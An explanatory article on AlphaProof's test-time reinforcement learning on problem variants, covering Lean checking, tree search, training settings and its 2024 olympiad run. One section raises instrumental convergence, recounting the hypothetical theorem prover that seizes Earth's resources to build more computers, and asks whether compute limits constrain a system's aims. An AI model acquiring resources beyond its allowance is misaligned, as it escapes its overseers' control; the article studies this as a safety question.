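# Test-time reinforcement learning on problem variants in AlphaProof, and whether it adds an objective beyond proving one statement

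## AlphaProof, formal proof and the question about objectives

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, an AI system that proves mathematical theorems, in July 2024 and published its methods in the journal *Nature* in November 2025. The system works in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call it an agent inspired by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Together with a companion system for geometry, AlphaProof achieved a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school-age mathematicians.

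On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated a great many variants of the statement it had to prove, such as special cases or possible lemmas, and kept training its neural network on them until it found a proof or stopped. This is called test-time reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero does not do it during a game. It is not obvious whether a system has one aim or several when its job is to prove one statement but it earns rewards along the way for proving others. This question also matters outside mathematics, and the answer depends on what counts as success in such a system and which of its parts makes the choices.

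### Lean and its checker

A mathematician who writes a proof in English relies on other mathematicians to find the gaps. In Lean a program called the kernel does that work. Here is a theorem with a three-line proof, a shortened form of an example in Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial:

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
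  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The top line states that for any propositions p and q, if p holds (assumption `hp`) and q holds (assumption `hq`), then "p and q" holds. The three indented lines are the proof, and each is a tactic, meaning one proof step. The proof starts with one goal, p ∧ q. `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of p and a proof of q together make a proof of "p and q", so it replaces that goal with two, p and q. `exact hp` closes the first with the assumption that p holds, and `exact hq` closes the second with the assumption that q holds, which completes the proof.

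The proof state, meaning what is known and what remains to be proved, changes from line to line. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* defines it as an ordered sequence of goals, each with its own local assumptions. A tactic either fails or produces a list of new goals, which may be empty.

A single tactic can do much more than this. The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' article includes AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 olympiad, which states that if a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1, then (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1. The proof has two steps. The first uses a library theorem on weighted means to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure for inequalities, which does the algebra by combining facts that AlphaProof had to come up with, including the expanded cubes of a − b, b − c, c −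 d and 1 − a.

Tactics are instructions for building a proof. Lean follows them to construct a complete formal object, the proof term, which the kernel then checks. According to The Lean Language Reference, a bug in a tactic can therefore at worst cause a confusing error message, not a false theorem. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can run the same proof term through independently written checkers.

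### Reward without a human grader

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a rule scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program's parameters to make actions with good outcomes more likely. In AlphaProof, each action is a tactic applied to a proof state. An episode is one attempt to prove or disprove one statement, and the reward is counted over that attempt.

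The hard part of reinforcement learning is usually the rule for rewarding attempts. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) points out that language models working in ordinary language can produce reasoning steps that are plausible but wrong. Someone competent would have to read each attempt, and rewarding attempts that merely look right would train the system to write convincing proofs rather than correct ones. Lean's kernel can check millions of attempts without a human reader. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), which describes an earlier Lean prover, compares formal mathematics to games, where AI had already done very well. In both, a machine can determine whether an attempt succeeded.

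The kernel checks only whether a proof is valid. Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, announced the system on the Lean community's chat in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, and the first readers found its proofs correct but bizarre. The mathematician Floris van Doorn described one that starts with an induction on the number 12, does the whole argument in the base case, and leaves only a trivial induction step. The kernel accepts proofs with such detours. It also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its human author intended, which becomes important once machines write the statements.

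### How the search works

A proof of any length is one path among an enormous number of possible ones, so a prover needs a way to choose which paths to search. AlphaZero paired a neural network with a tree search. The network quickly estimates which moves are good and how promising a position is, and the search plays the moves out and corrects those estimates. AlphaProof applies this method to proof states. Wieser confirmed to the Lean users that the search itself runs in the formal language, so AlphaProof does not draft an argument in English and translate it afterwards.

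Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, set out one such loop in detail for a prover they built at Meta. Each round has three stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the statement to be proved, the search walks down through the states it has already reached and picks a tactic at each. The choice weighs the network's initial preference for a tactic against the tactic's average result so far, W/N, where N counts earlier visits and W adds up the values they returned. With few visits the network's preference dominates; with many, the average does.
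2. *Expansion.* At a state with no tactics tried yet, the network proposes some and Lean runs them. The search throws away those that Lean rejects and adds the new goals that the others produce. AlphaProof's network proposed six tactics at a time, according to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues.
3. *Back-propagation.* A solved goal gets the value 1 and a dead end 0. For anything in between the network estimates the chance of a proof, and these values travel back up the tree and update W and N for the next round.

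When the search finds a complete proof, training moves the network toward the tactics in it, and the next search begins with better guesses.

Proofs differ from board games in ways that make this harder. A chess position has a finite list of legal moves, but a tactic may contain any mathematical expression, so the network has to generate tactics and not just rank them. A weak chess move may still leave the game winnable, whereas a careless tactic can turn a true goal into a false one. In an example from the Lean tutorial, the `generalize` tactic replaces the 3 in 2 + 3 = 5 with an arbitrary variable. The new goal is to prove 2 + x = 5 for every x, which is false, so any further search from that goal is wasted.

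The difference that matters most for AlphaProof is that a prover has no opponent to practice against. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of about its own strength. OpenAI noted that when a statement is too hard, there is no obvious way to turn it into easier intermediate statements for the prover to work on first. OpenAI instead trained its prover on statements of graded difficulty that people had gathered by hand, and the prover raised the best result on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, from 29.3% to 41.2%. AlphaProof's variants address the same shortage of suitable practice statements, but they are tailored to a single problem.

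### When a step splits the proof

In the three-line example, proving "p and q" requires proving both p and q. Induction works the same way. Lample and colleagues use induction on k to prove that, for whole numbers, if n ≤ m then n + k ≤ m + k. This leaves two subgoals, and both must be proved. The base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, is just the assumption. The other subgoal is to get from n + k ≤ m + k to n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, which follows from a library theorem about adding 1 to both sides.

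A proof search branches over both tactics and subgoals. It needs only one tactic that works at a given state, but if that tactic leaves several subgoals, it must prove all of them. In a game, AlphaZero's search can concentrate on the opponent's likeliest replies, whereas a proof search cannot skip a subgoal because it is difficult.

The scoring has to respect this. In the Meta system the value of a split is the product of the values of its subgoals: for a tactic t that turns the goal g into subgoals c₁, …, cₙ,

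v(g) = v(c₁) × v(c₂) × … × v(cₙ).

If one subgoal looks 90% provable and the other 10%, the split scores 0.09, the product of the two. The formula assumes that success on one subgoal is independent of success on another, which its inventors adopt for simplicity. AlphaProof seems to have used a different rule. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by the team member Julian Schrittwieser, describes a special node for splits that passes up the value of the hardest subproof. That rule would give 0.10 in this example, but with two subgoals at 50% each it gives 0.50 where the product gives 0.25. The notes are second-hand. The supplement lists a search setting for "AND" nodes, which is consistent with special treatment of splits but doesn't establish the exact rule. Under either rule, a split scores near zero if any subgoal looks almost impossible to prove.

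### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof's prover network has 3 billion parameters and went through three stages of ordinary training before any work on variants. The figures come from the supplement by Hubert and colleagues unless another source is cited.

The first stage was pre-training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the notes on Schrittwieser's post are right, the text was mathematics and code rather than a broad sample of the web. The network then learned by imitation from 300,000 pairs from Mathlib, the Lean community's library of formal mathematics. Each pair consists of a proof state and the tactic that the library's proof uses at that point. This stage took only 500 training steps of 4,096 examples each, or roughly seven passes over the data.

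Imitation could not go much further, because people have written so little formal mathematics. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that one of the largest formal libraries, for the proof assistant Isabelle, came to 180 megabytes. AlphaProof therefore needed to find its own proofs, which required statements to work on. DeepMind got them by autoformalization, the machine translation of problems from ordinary language into formal statements. Google DeepMind reported that a version of Google's Gemini model, fine-tuned for the purpose, translated about one million problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the article, says this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

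The third stage was reinforcement learning on these statements, for a million training steps. The search attempted a statement, Lean checked the outcome, and the network trained on the verified proofs. Half of the attempts tried to prove the statement's negation. A tenth of the training data still came from Mathlib, presumably to keep the network from drifting away from ordinary Lean.

A component called the matchmaker selected the next statement and set how much search it got. A new statement started with 250 simulations (rounds of search), and each failure raised the allowance by 17%, up to a cap of 16,000. A statement had to fail 27 times to reach the cap, so the system didn't search at length on statements that might be impossible until shorter searches had failed. The matchmaker also gave little or no weight to statements the system had already settled. The selection weights were 1.0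 for statements in the category "interesting", 0.1 for undecided ones, 0.001 for those fully proved and zero for those disproved.

### Why a bad translation can be a good exercise

Autoformalization is error-prone. Wu and colleagues inspected 150 competition problems that OpenAI's Codex model had translated for Isabelle and judged 38 of the translations (25.3%) perfect. In 46 cases the model had failed to match an informal concept with its formal counterpart, and in 26 it had dropped or garbled an assumption. Such translations still helped train a neural prover. Its success rate on miniF2F rose from 29.6% to 35.2% after the researchers had it search for proofs of machine-translated statements and trained it on the proofs it found.

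A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because the checker judges a proof against the formal statement, whatever the English original was. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that 2n > n for every positive whole number n, and the translation loses the word "positive". The new statement is false because it fails at n = 0, but a system that spends half its attempts on disproofs can learn from disproving it. Other errors produce a true statement that is easier or stranger than the original, and a proof of that statement is just as valid. The blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, which draws on a talk by the AlphaProof researcher Thomas Hubert, says that DeepMind just needed a lot of problems in Lean.

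This tolerance has limits. A translation that isn't well-formed Lean is useless, and the system learns almost nothing from a trivial one. The target statement must be translated correctly, because otherwise the system would prove the wrong statement and Lean would accept the proof. DeepMind had people translate the olympiad problems by hand.

### The question about objectives

In ordinary training, each statement is only an exercise for making the network better at proving things in general. Test-time reinforcement learning applies the same procedure when the goal is to prove one particular statement, which raises the question of whether it adds an objective beyond proving that statement.

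The subgoals inside a proof do not raise this difficulty. The search works on the base case of an induction only because the target's proof requires it, and a proof of the base case becomes part of that proof. Variants are generally not tied to the target in this way. A proof of a special case does not prove the general statement, though a proof of a generalization does prove the target. An episode on a variant is rewarded for settling the variant, whether or not this helps with the target. The first question is whether training on variants gives the system an aim beyond proving the target, or whether the variants are only a means to it.

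Instrumental convergence is the thesis that advanced AI agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. More computing power is useful for almost any goal, and an agent that is switched off will not reach its goal. In an old illustration, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a theorem prover with the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build itself more computers.

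AlphaProof resembles that machine, at least outwardly. On hard problems, it used far more computing than on easy ones and changed its own network to get better at the task. The search in each attempt and the computing for each problem were both limited. The second question is therefore whether those limits restrict what the system is trying to do, or only how much of it the system can get done. Anyone making a safety argument that relies on the limits needs to know which.

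A theorem prover is a convenient place to test such claims because so much of it can be inspected. With a general-purpose assistant, it is hard to settle what the training rewarded, and anything the assistant writes about survival or power may echo the human writing it learned from. AlphaProof's success condition is exact, its prover can only propose tactics, and its engineers wrote the rules that pick the next statement and limit the search. It is also a serious test case, since it pursues difficult goals with a great deal of computing and changes itself along the way. If somebody says that such a system has acquired a further aim, one can ask whether that aim is in the network's weights, in the search, or in the outer loop, which is the machinery that generates the variants, schedules the attempts and updates the weights.

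## How AlphaProof trained on variants of one problem

Test-time reinforcement learning changed AlphaProof's outer loop, which supplied the statements to prove, far more than its prover. The network still proposed tactics, the tree search still explored them, and Lean still checked the results. In main training, AlphaProof worked through a large collection of translated competition problems. According to Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind's latest*, the system began at test time by generating a new training set from the one problem it was trying to prove.

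| Step | What carries it out | Does it change during the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the target in Lean | People, for the olympiad problems | No |
| Generate variants | A language model | Not established |
| Pick a statement and set its search allowance | The matchmaker | Its record of past attempts grows |
| Search for a proof or disproof | The prover network and the tree search | The network does; the search procedure does not |
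| Check each proof | Lean | No |
| Update the weights | A training program | It changes the network, under settings that engineers chose |
| Attempt the target again | The prover network, with its new weights | As above |

Google DeepMind describes a loop in which verified proofs reinforce the language model inside the prover, and does not mention training any other part. As far as anyone has described, then, what AlphaProof learned about a hard problem went into the weights of the prover network.

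### The formal target

Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad, for example, asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor (gcd) of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The pair a = 2, b = 3 fails, because the gcd is 35 at n = 5, 1 at n = 6, 7 at n = 11 and 1 at n = 12.

Lean can only check a claim, so when a problem asks for an answer, the target has to include one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers for problems of this kind, according to a passage from the *Nature* article that a reader quoted in Wieser's 2025 thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. The right answer here is the single pair a = b = 1, so the target becomes the claim that the gcd is eventually constant if and only if a = 1 and b = 1.

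A short proof turns on the number ab + 1, which appears nowhere in the problem.

1. The number ab + 1 has no factor in common with a or b. By a theorem of Euler's there is then a number m such that aᵐ and bᵐ both leave remainder 1 on division by ab + 1, and the same holds for every multiple of m.
2. Let n be one less than a multiple of m. Then a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab. The first term is 1 more than a multiple of ab + 1 and the second is 1 less, so ab + 1 divides the sum. Since it has no factor in common with a, it must divide aⁿ + b. Swapping a and b shows that it divides bⁿ + a as well.
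3. Suppose the gcd settles at some value g. By step 2, ab + 1 divides g, so it divides aⁿ + b for every large n, including the multiples of m. But when n is a multiple of m, aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b. So ab + 1 divides b + 1, which forces a = 1. The same argument with a and b swapped gives b = 1.
4. When a = b = 1, both numbers are 2 for every n, so the gcd is always 2.

For a = 2 and b = 3, ab + 1 is 7 and m can be 6, which is why multiples of 7 appeared at n = 5 and n = 11 but not at n = 6 or n = 12. The hard part is thinking of ab + 1. A search that never introduces it can use a lot of compute without getting closer to a proof by this route.

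### What variants look like

The following variants of the problem are illustrations, not ones that AlphaProof generated.

- *A special case.* Set b = 1. The claim is that gcd(aⁿ + 1, a + 1) is eventually constant only if a = 1. For odd n, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the gcd is a + 1. For even n, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the gcd is at most 2. These can agree only if a = 1.
- *A bounded case.* If a and b are both at most 10 and the gcd is eventually constant, then a = b = 1. This leaves 99 pairs to rule out, and arithmetic with specific numbers, like the remainders on division by 7 above, deals with each.
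- *A generalization.* For every positive whole number c, gcd(aⁿ + cb, bⁿ + ca) is eventually constant if and only if a = b = 1. Setting c = 1 gives the target. The same proof works with cab + 1 in place of ab + 1.
- *A lemma.* However large N is, there is some n ≥ N for which ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. This is what steps 1 and 2 establish.

In Lean the lemma could look like this, with `sorry` marking the place where the prover has to supply a proof:

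```
theorem key_lemma (a b N : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    ∃ n ≥ N, a * b + 1 ∣ a ^ n + b ∧ a * b + 1 ∣ b ^ n + a := by
  sorry
```

A generator can also easily produce a false variant that is close to a true one, such as the claim that ab + 1 divides the gcd for every n. When a = 1, b = 2 and n = 2, the two numbers are 3 and 5, so their gcd is 1, which is not divisible by ab + 1 = 3. Disproving this claim is still useful practice, because both the disproof and the proof of the target depend on the choice of n.

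These variants would help in different ways. A proof of the generalization contains a proof of the target, but it is no easier to find. The lemma supplies the idea that is not apparent from the target. The special case b = 1 proves nothing about other values of b, but its proof, like the full one, compares the gcd at two well-chosen kinds of exponent. It also makes the key number, ab + 1, easy to find, because ab + 1 becomes a + 1, which is already in the statement. A prover trained on that proof would presumably be more likely to compare two exponents when it returned to the target. It would still have to discover which exponents to compare and what to divide by.

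Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, relays examples of AlphaProof's variants from a podcast with Pushmeet Kohli, who advised the project. The examples are proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. In Krywko's account, some variants were simpler than the original, some were more general, and some were only loosely related to it.

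### Who wrote them, and how many

David Silver, another adviser to the project, showed a diagram of the loop in a 2024 talk. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, summarized it in Wieser's earlier thread. He wrote that a variant generator makes many variants of the problem, and the prover tries to prove or disprove each one, learning as it goes. The generator is thus separate from the prover. The notes in *AlphaProof Paper* describe it as a language model that rewords the question thousands of times. It is unclear whether the generator wrote new variants in response to earlier results or produced them all before training began. If it did respond to results, it would have helped direct the training rather than mainly supplying exercises.

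Accounts of the number of variants also differ. The abstract by Hubert and colleagues refers to "millions of related problem variants", while student slides also titled *alphaproof and the imo* put the figure at hundreds of thousands for a target problem. The abstract is more authoritative because the people who built the system wrote it. But it refers to the most difficult problems in the plural and gives no figure for each, so the millions could be a total across several problems. Either way, nobody could have written so many practice statements by hand for one problem. OpenAI's earlier prover relied on people to gather statements of graded difficulty, whereas AlphaProof used the generator for this.

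A large number of variants also makes it more likely that some are suitably difficult. The prover has no successful proofs to learn from if it cannot solve any of them, and it has little left to learn if it can solve them all immediately. Rute guessed that the variants gave AlphaProof a mix of easy and hard problems. If the difficulty varies enough, the prover can start with the variants it can already solve, and training on those proofs may help it solve slightly harder ones.

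### Choosing the next statement

A small example shows how strongly the matchmaker's weights from main training steer the search effort. Suppose that there are 1,000 statements and that the matchmaker draws them at random in proportion to their weights:

| Category | Statements | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 71.2% |
| Undecided | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 28.5% |
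| Fully proved | 450 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.3% |
| Disproved | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The weights are AlphaProof's, but the numbers of statements are invented. Fully proved statements make up almost half of this collection, yet the matchmaker picks one only about three times in a thousand draws. An interesting statement comes up ten times as often as an undecided one. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues does not define the technical label "interesting", but the contrast with "fully proved" suggests that it refers to statements the prover can settle only some of the time.

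As a prover improves, this rule moves it on to statements it still has difficulty proving. The supplement lists the weights only for main training and has a dash in the test-time column, so it is unclear whether the same weights governed the choice among variants. It also doesn't give a separate weight for the target.

It does list several other settings for both kinds of training:

| Setting | Main training | Test-time RL |
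|---|---|---|
| Starting search allowance, in simulations | 250 | 125 |
| Growth of the allowance after each failure | × 1.17 | × 2 |
| Cap on the allowance | 16,000 | – |
| Share of attempts that aim at a disproof | 50% | – |
| Supervised share of the training data | 10% | 25% |
| Replay buffer, in pairs of proof state and tactic | 60 million | 20 million |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |

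The dashes appear in the original without explanation. The dash for disproofs, at least, does not show that the system stopped attempting them, because Krywko and Rute (summarizing Silver's talk) both describe AlphaProof disproving variants as well as proving them.

The first two rows produce very different schedules. In main training, a statement reaches the cap of 16,000 simulations only at its 27th failure. At test time the allowance after k failures is 125 × 2ᵏ, so that successive failures give

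125 → 250 → 500 → 1,000 → 2,000 → 4,000 → 8,000 → 16,000.

A statement reaches the same figure after seven failures, whereas in main training seven failures would give it an allowance of only about 750.

If each failed attempt uses its full allowance, a statement in main training uses roughly 100,000 simulations before its first attempt at 16,000. At test time, the seven failed attempts before that point use 15,875 in total, slightly fewer than the next attempt alone. Doubling the allowance therefore wastes relatively few simulations on searches that are too short, and starting low limits the number used on easy variants.

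The supplement does not explain why the schedules differ, but the tasks suggest a reason. Main training had to cover 80 million statements, some of them hopelessly mistranslated, and could return to a difficult one much later. Test-time training targets a single difficult statement, so it makes sense to find out sooner which variants a long search could solve. It is unclear whether the allowance stopped growing at 16,000. Without a cap, it would reach 128,000 after ten failures.

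### From checked proofs to new weights

When the search finds a proof and Lean accepts it, the system gains a reward and new training material. Krywko reports that AlphaProof received a reward for each statement it proved or disproved and a penalty for each step it took, which encourages short proofs. The student slides give the penalty as −1 per step, so a proof of five tactics loses 5 points and a proof of twelve loses 12. The penalty doesn't guarantee concise proofs, and AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 opens with a pointless induction on the number 12. Because the reward is for the statement being attempted, it bears on whether training on variants adds a second objective.

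A proof also breaks up into pairs of proof state and tactic, like those from Mathlib, so a proof of ten tactics gives ten training examples. In main training, errors in the network's choice of tactics counted for a thousand times as much as errors in its estimates of how promising a state is, with loss weights of 1.0 and 0.001. (A loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, although the two errors may be on different scales, so the ratio does not show their actual influence.)

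The pairs go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the training program draws examples from. At test time, the buffer was a third of its size in main training. If proofs averaged ten tactics, 20 million pairs would be about two million proofs. Replay buffers normally discard their oldest contents as new ones arrive, so a smaller buffer should keep training closer to what the prover has found recently. That would suit a loop meant to change the prover quickly.

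The supervised share of the training examples rose from one in ten in main training to one in four at test time. In main training these examples came entirely from Mathlib, but at test time they also included samples from the model that main training had produced. Training on a narrow range of statements can make a neural network worse at everything else. After training on many gcd problems, the prover might get worse at inequalities, which could matter if the proof it needs involves one. The extra examples were probably there to prevent that, by continuing to train the network on human proofs and its own earlier outputs. So the aim was to adapt a general prover to each problem rather than start from nothing.

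The 2.5 million training steps are harder to interpret. A step is one update of the weights, and in main training each step used 4,096 examples. The supplement has a dash in place of this number for test-time training, so 2.5 times as many steps as in main training may not mean 2.5 times as much data. It is also unclear whether every target received all 2.5 million steps or whether that figure is a maximum. Even so, the number of steps is of the same order of magnitude as in main training, so this was clearly a substantial retraining of the network rather than a light adjustment.

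### Returning to the target

AlphaProof trains on variants so that it can attempt the original statement again with better weights. Google DeepMind says the loop reinforced proofs of variants "until a full solution could be found", which implies that the system attempted the original statement repeatedly during training. cnfjlhj and Codex (2026), in *AlphaProof*, a set of machine-assisted notes in Chinese on a lecture by Thomas Hubert, describe something more like two stages, in which AlphaProof trains a specialist version of the network on the variants and then goes back to the original problem. The descriptions are compatible if the system went back many times, each time with a more specialized network. It is not established how often it did so or how much search it used.

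AlphaProof's published proofs have no previously proved variants to cite, whereas a mathematician can cite any lemma they have already proved. Each proof in the supplement imports Mathlib, states a single theorem and proves it from there. If the prover had proved the lemma about ab + 1 as a variant, it would still have had to prove it again inside its proof of the target. The training would make that easier because the network would be more likely to choose the tactics that had worked before.

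The loop depends on a variant's training value rather than its logical strength, so a variant can be useful even when it implies nothing about the target, provided that its proof uses tactics the target also needs. For the same reason, a variant that does imply the target could be useless if the prover never settles it.

The benefit is also hard to trace because it is spread over 3 billion parameters. If AlphaProof had stored its lemmas and cited them, a reader could see which variants contributed to a proof. Lean guarantees that the proof is correct however AlphaProof found it, but not that any particular variant helped enough to justify the computing it used.

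### Why learning could beat more searching

It is not obvious that a prover should use its computing power to train rather than to search for longer. Rute argued in July 2024 that training is better because running separate searches wastes much of what each one finds. He wrote this days after DeepMind's announcement, well before the technical details were public.

The simplest method has a language model write many complete proofs independently, so later attempts don't benefit from earlier failures. Tree search is more efficient because proofs that begin the same way share their opening steps. But the search still doesn't use results from one branch to improve another, so a type of subgoal that is hard to prove in one branch may be just as hard in the next. Provers often run several separate trees to get a greater variety of attempts, and each tree then repeats work done in the others.

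Rute objects that storing solved goals in a cache fails as a remedy when two goals are similar but not equivalent. In the gcd problem, suppose one search has shown how to make ab + 1 divide aⁿ + b, and another search, on the generalized problem, needs cab + 1 to divide aⁿ + cb. The same argument works, but the cache has no entry for the new goal. A network trained on the earlier proof could still propose the right tactics, because it can respond to similar goals as well as identical ones. In Wieser's thread, Rute called this a fuzzy way of caching.

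Rute also suggested that such a system might learn from its search even before it had proved the target. It could learn to avoid tactics that had failed in similar states and to favor those that had closed subgoals. It could also train on the search's revised estimates of how promising each state is. This training could reduce duplicated effort. For example, a language model might propose both `intro n` and `intro m`, which differ only in the name they give a variable, and could learn not to try both. These were conjectures about AlphaProof. DeepMind's own account mentions verified proofs as the material for reinforcement and does not discuss what the system learned from failures.

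The advantage grows the longer the system works on a problem. Updating a large network takes a lot of compute, and on a problem that a few minutes of search can solve, the updates would never save as much compute as they use. Over hours or days, the same kinds of subgoals recur, and each improvement in the network helps all later searches. Rute thought that learning would be much more efficient than the existing methods at that scale, but he still wanted to see ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributes.

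Rute could name only one earlier work that used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem, a prover called TacticZero, although training on a collection of theorems was already common. Another participant, Tyler Josephson, brought up DreamCoder, an AI system that learns to write programs. Rute agreed that it was relevant, because DreamCoder adds synthetic problems to its own collection in what its designers call a dream phase. He regarded AlphaProof's generation of statements at test time as a similar idea. AlphaProof combines learning on a single theorem, as in TacticZero, with generating its own practice problems, as in DreamCoder.

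Kohli said on a podcast that earlier approaches could not solve these olympiad problems even with months of computing, and Rute took this as further evidence that training on variants was the main thing AlphaProof added. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because AlphaProof's main training, which used millions of translated problems, also differed from that of earlier provers. Its solve rates on benchmarks rose with test-time training, but so did the computing per problem, which alone could explain part of the gain.

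Searches that rely on the same network can also all repeat the same mistake, which is less likely when searches are independent. If checking small cases solves most of the solvable gcd variants, training may push the network toward that method, which cannot prove a claim about all a and b. Rute expected that running searches with different goals and settings could preserve variety, and a broad set of variants also does this. A fair test of his argument would compare a prover that trains on variants with one that only searches, giving both the same starting network and the same amount of computing.

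## The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad run

In July 2024 AlphaProof attempted five of the six problems in that year's olympiad, all except the geometry problem. People, Google's Gemini model and the prover each made some of the decisions, and how much of the score can be attributed to AlphaProof depends on which decisions it made.

### From the exam paper to a Lean target

According to cnfjlhj and Codex, the team had to decide how to handle geometry in January 2024, months before the contest, because Mathlib contained little of the plane geometry that olympiad problems need. They assigned geometry to a separate system, AlphaGeometry, and the other subjects to AlphaProof. After the problems were released, Lean experts translated them by hand.

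Each of the three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. In Lean it looks roughly like this:

```
theorem p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋} = _ := by
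  sorry
```

The underscore is a blank for the answer. Wieser confirmed to the Lean users that AlphaProof received statements with this blank. The published versions are filled in, which led some readers to think that people had supplied the answers.

Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the candidate answers. It could run Python code, and its prompt included human-written examples. The answer to Problem 1 is the even integers. If α = 2k, the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Wrong candidates are often quick to rule out. For example, "all integers" is wrong because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, and "all multiples of 4" is wrong because it leaves out 2.

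According to a participant in Wieser's thread, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who graded the proofs, explained that the system eliminated many candidates with easy counterexamples. Google DeepMind says that AlphaProof proves or disproves candidates by searching in Lean, so the prover probably did this filtering itself. cnfjlhj and Codex instead credit an "oracle". This would be a serious problem if it meant someone who knew the answers, but the word is probably a slip in the notes. When the mathematician Heather Macbeth asked whether AlphaProof had been given the answers, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that it had not, and that he would otherwise have torn the claim to shreds.

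Test-time RL then ran on what remained. The decisions were divided as follows:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which system worked on which subject | People |
| How to state each problem in Lean | People |
| Which answers to consider | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with examples by people |
| Which answers to reject | Probably the prover, by disproving them |
| Which variants to train on | A language model wrote them; the matchmaker scheduled them |
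| Which proof steps to take | The prover network and the tree search |
| Whether a proof was valid | Lean |
| Whether to continue with Problem 3 | People |
| How many points to award | Gowers and Joseph Myers |

People also had to judge whether an answer was acceptable. For example, filling the blank in Problem 1 with the set on the left-hand side makes the statement true and trivial to prove, but no olympiad grader would accept that answer. Nobody on the team helped with the proofs. Lean experts added the explanatory comments in the published versions afterwards.

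### Twenty-eight points in three days

AlphaProof solved Problems 1 and 6, which are algebra, and Problem 2, which is number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, the geometry problem, 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved Problem 3 or Problem 5, which are both combinatorics. Gowers and Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave each solution full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof earned 21 of these.

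The gold-medal threshold was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. One more point would have been enough for gold, which helps explain why the team kept AlphaProof running on Problem 3. A Lean proof is either complete or not, but human graders can award a point for a useful intermediate result. AlphaProof seemed close to such a result, so the team gave it an extra day. According to cnfjlhj and Codex, it did not make enough progress to earn the point.

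Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions, each with three problems. Google DeepMind reported that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. The quick one was the geometry problem, which AlphaProof did not solve, so all of AlphaProof's solutions took longer. Three days is eight times as long as contestants get for the whole exam, and Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems in that time.

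Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much computation AlphaProof used, because the announcement doesn't say how many chips were running. With more chips, AlphaProof could have searched for proofs of more variants at once, although it would still have had to update its weights one step at a time. By the 2025 olympiad, AI no longer needed more time than the human contestants. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI system scored 35 points within the contestants' two sessions, and that a Google DeepMind system achieved the same score.

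### Problem 2 and the number ab + 1

AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 uses ab + 1, the key to the short proof given earlier. Its argument is close to the neatest official solution, which Myers took from mathematician Ben Green's mark scheme.

The main difference is that AlphaProof first shows that if ab + 1 divides the eventual gcd, then a = b = 1, and only then shows that ab + 1 does divide it. A person would be unlikely to work out the consequences of a claim before knowing whether it was true. The order need not reflect foresight, though. AlphaProof's proofs often use the Lean tactic `suffices`, which replaces a goal with a claim that would be enough to prove it. The prover must show both that the claim is enough and that it is true, and can do so in that order.

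Training on variants may explain the discovery of ab + 1, but there are other ways to find it. The special case b = 1 points to a + 1 and b = 2 points to 2a + 1, so solving both would suggest trying ab + 1 on the full problem. One can also find it by ignoring the requirement that n be positive and setting n = −1, which turns the two numbers in the problem into 1/a + b and 1/b + a, or (ab + 1)/a and (ab + 1)/b. And ab + 1 is a natural choice when looking for a number that shares no factor with a or b.

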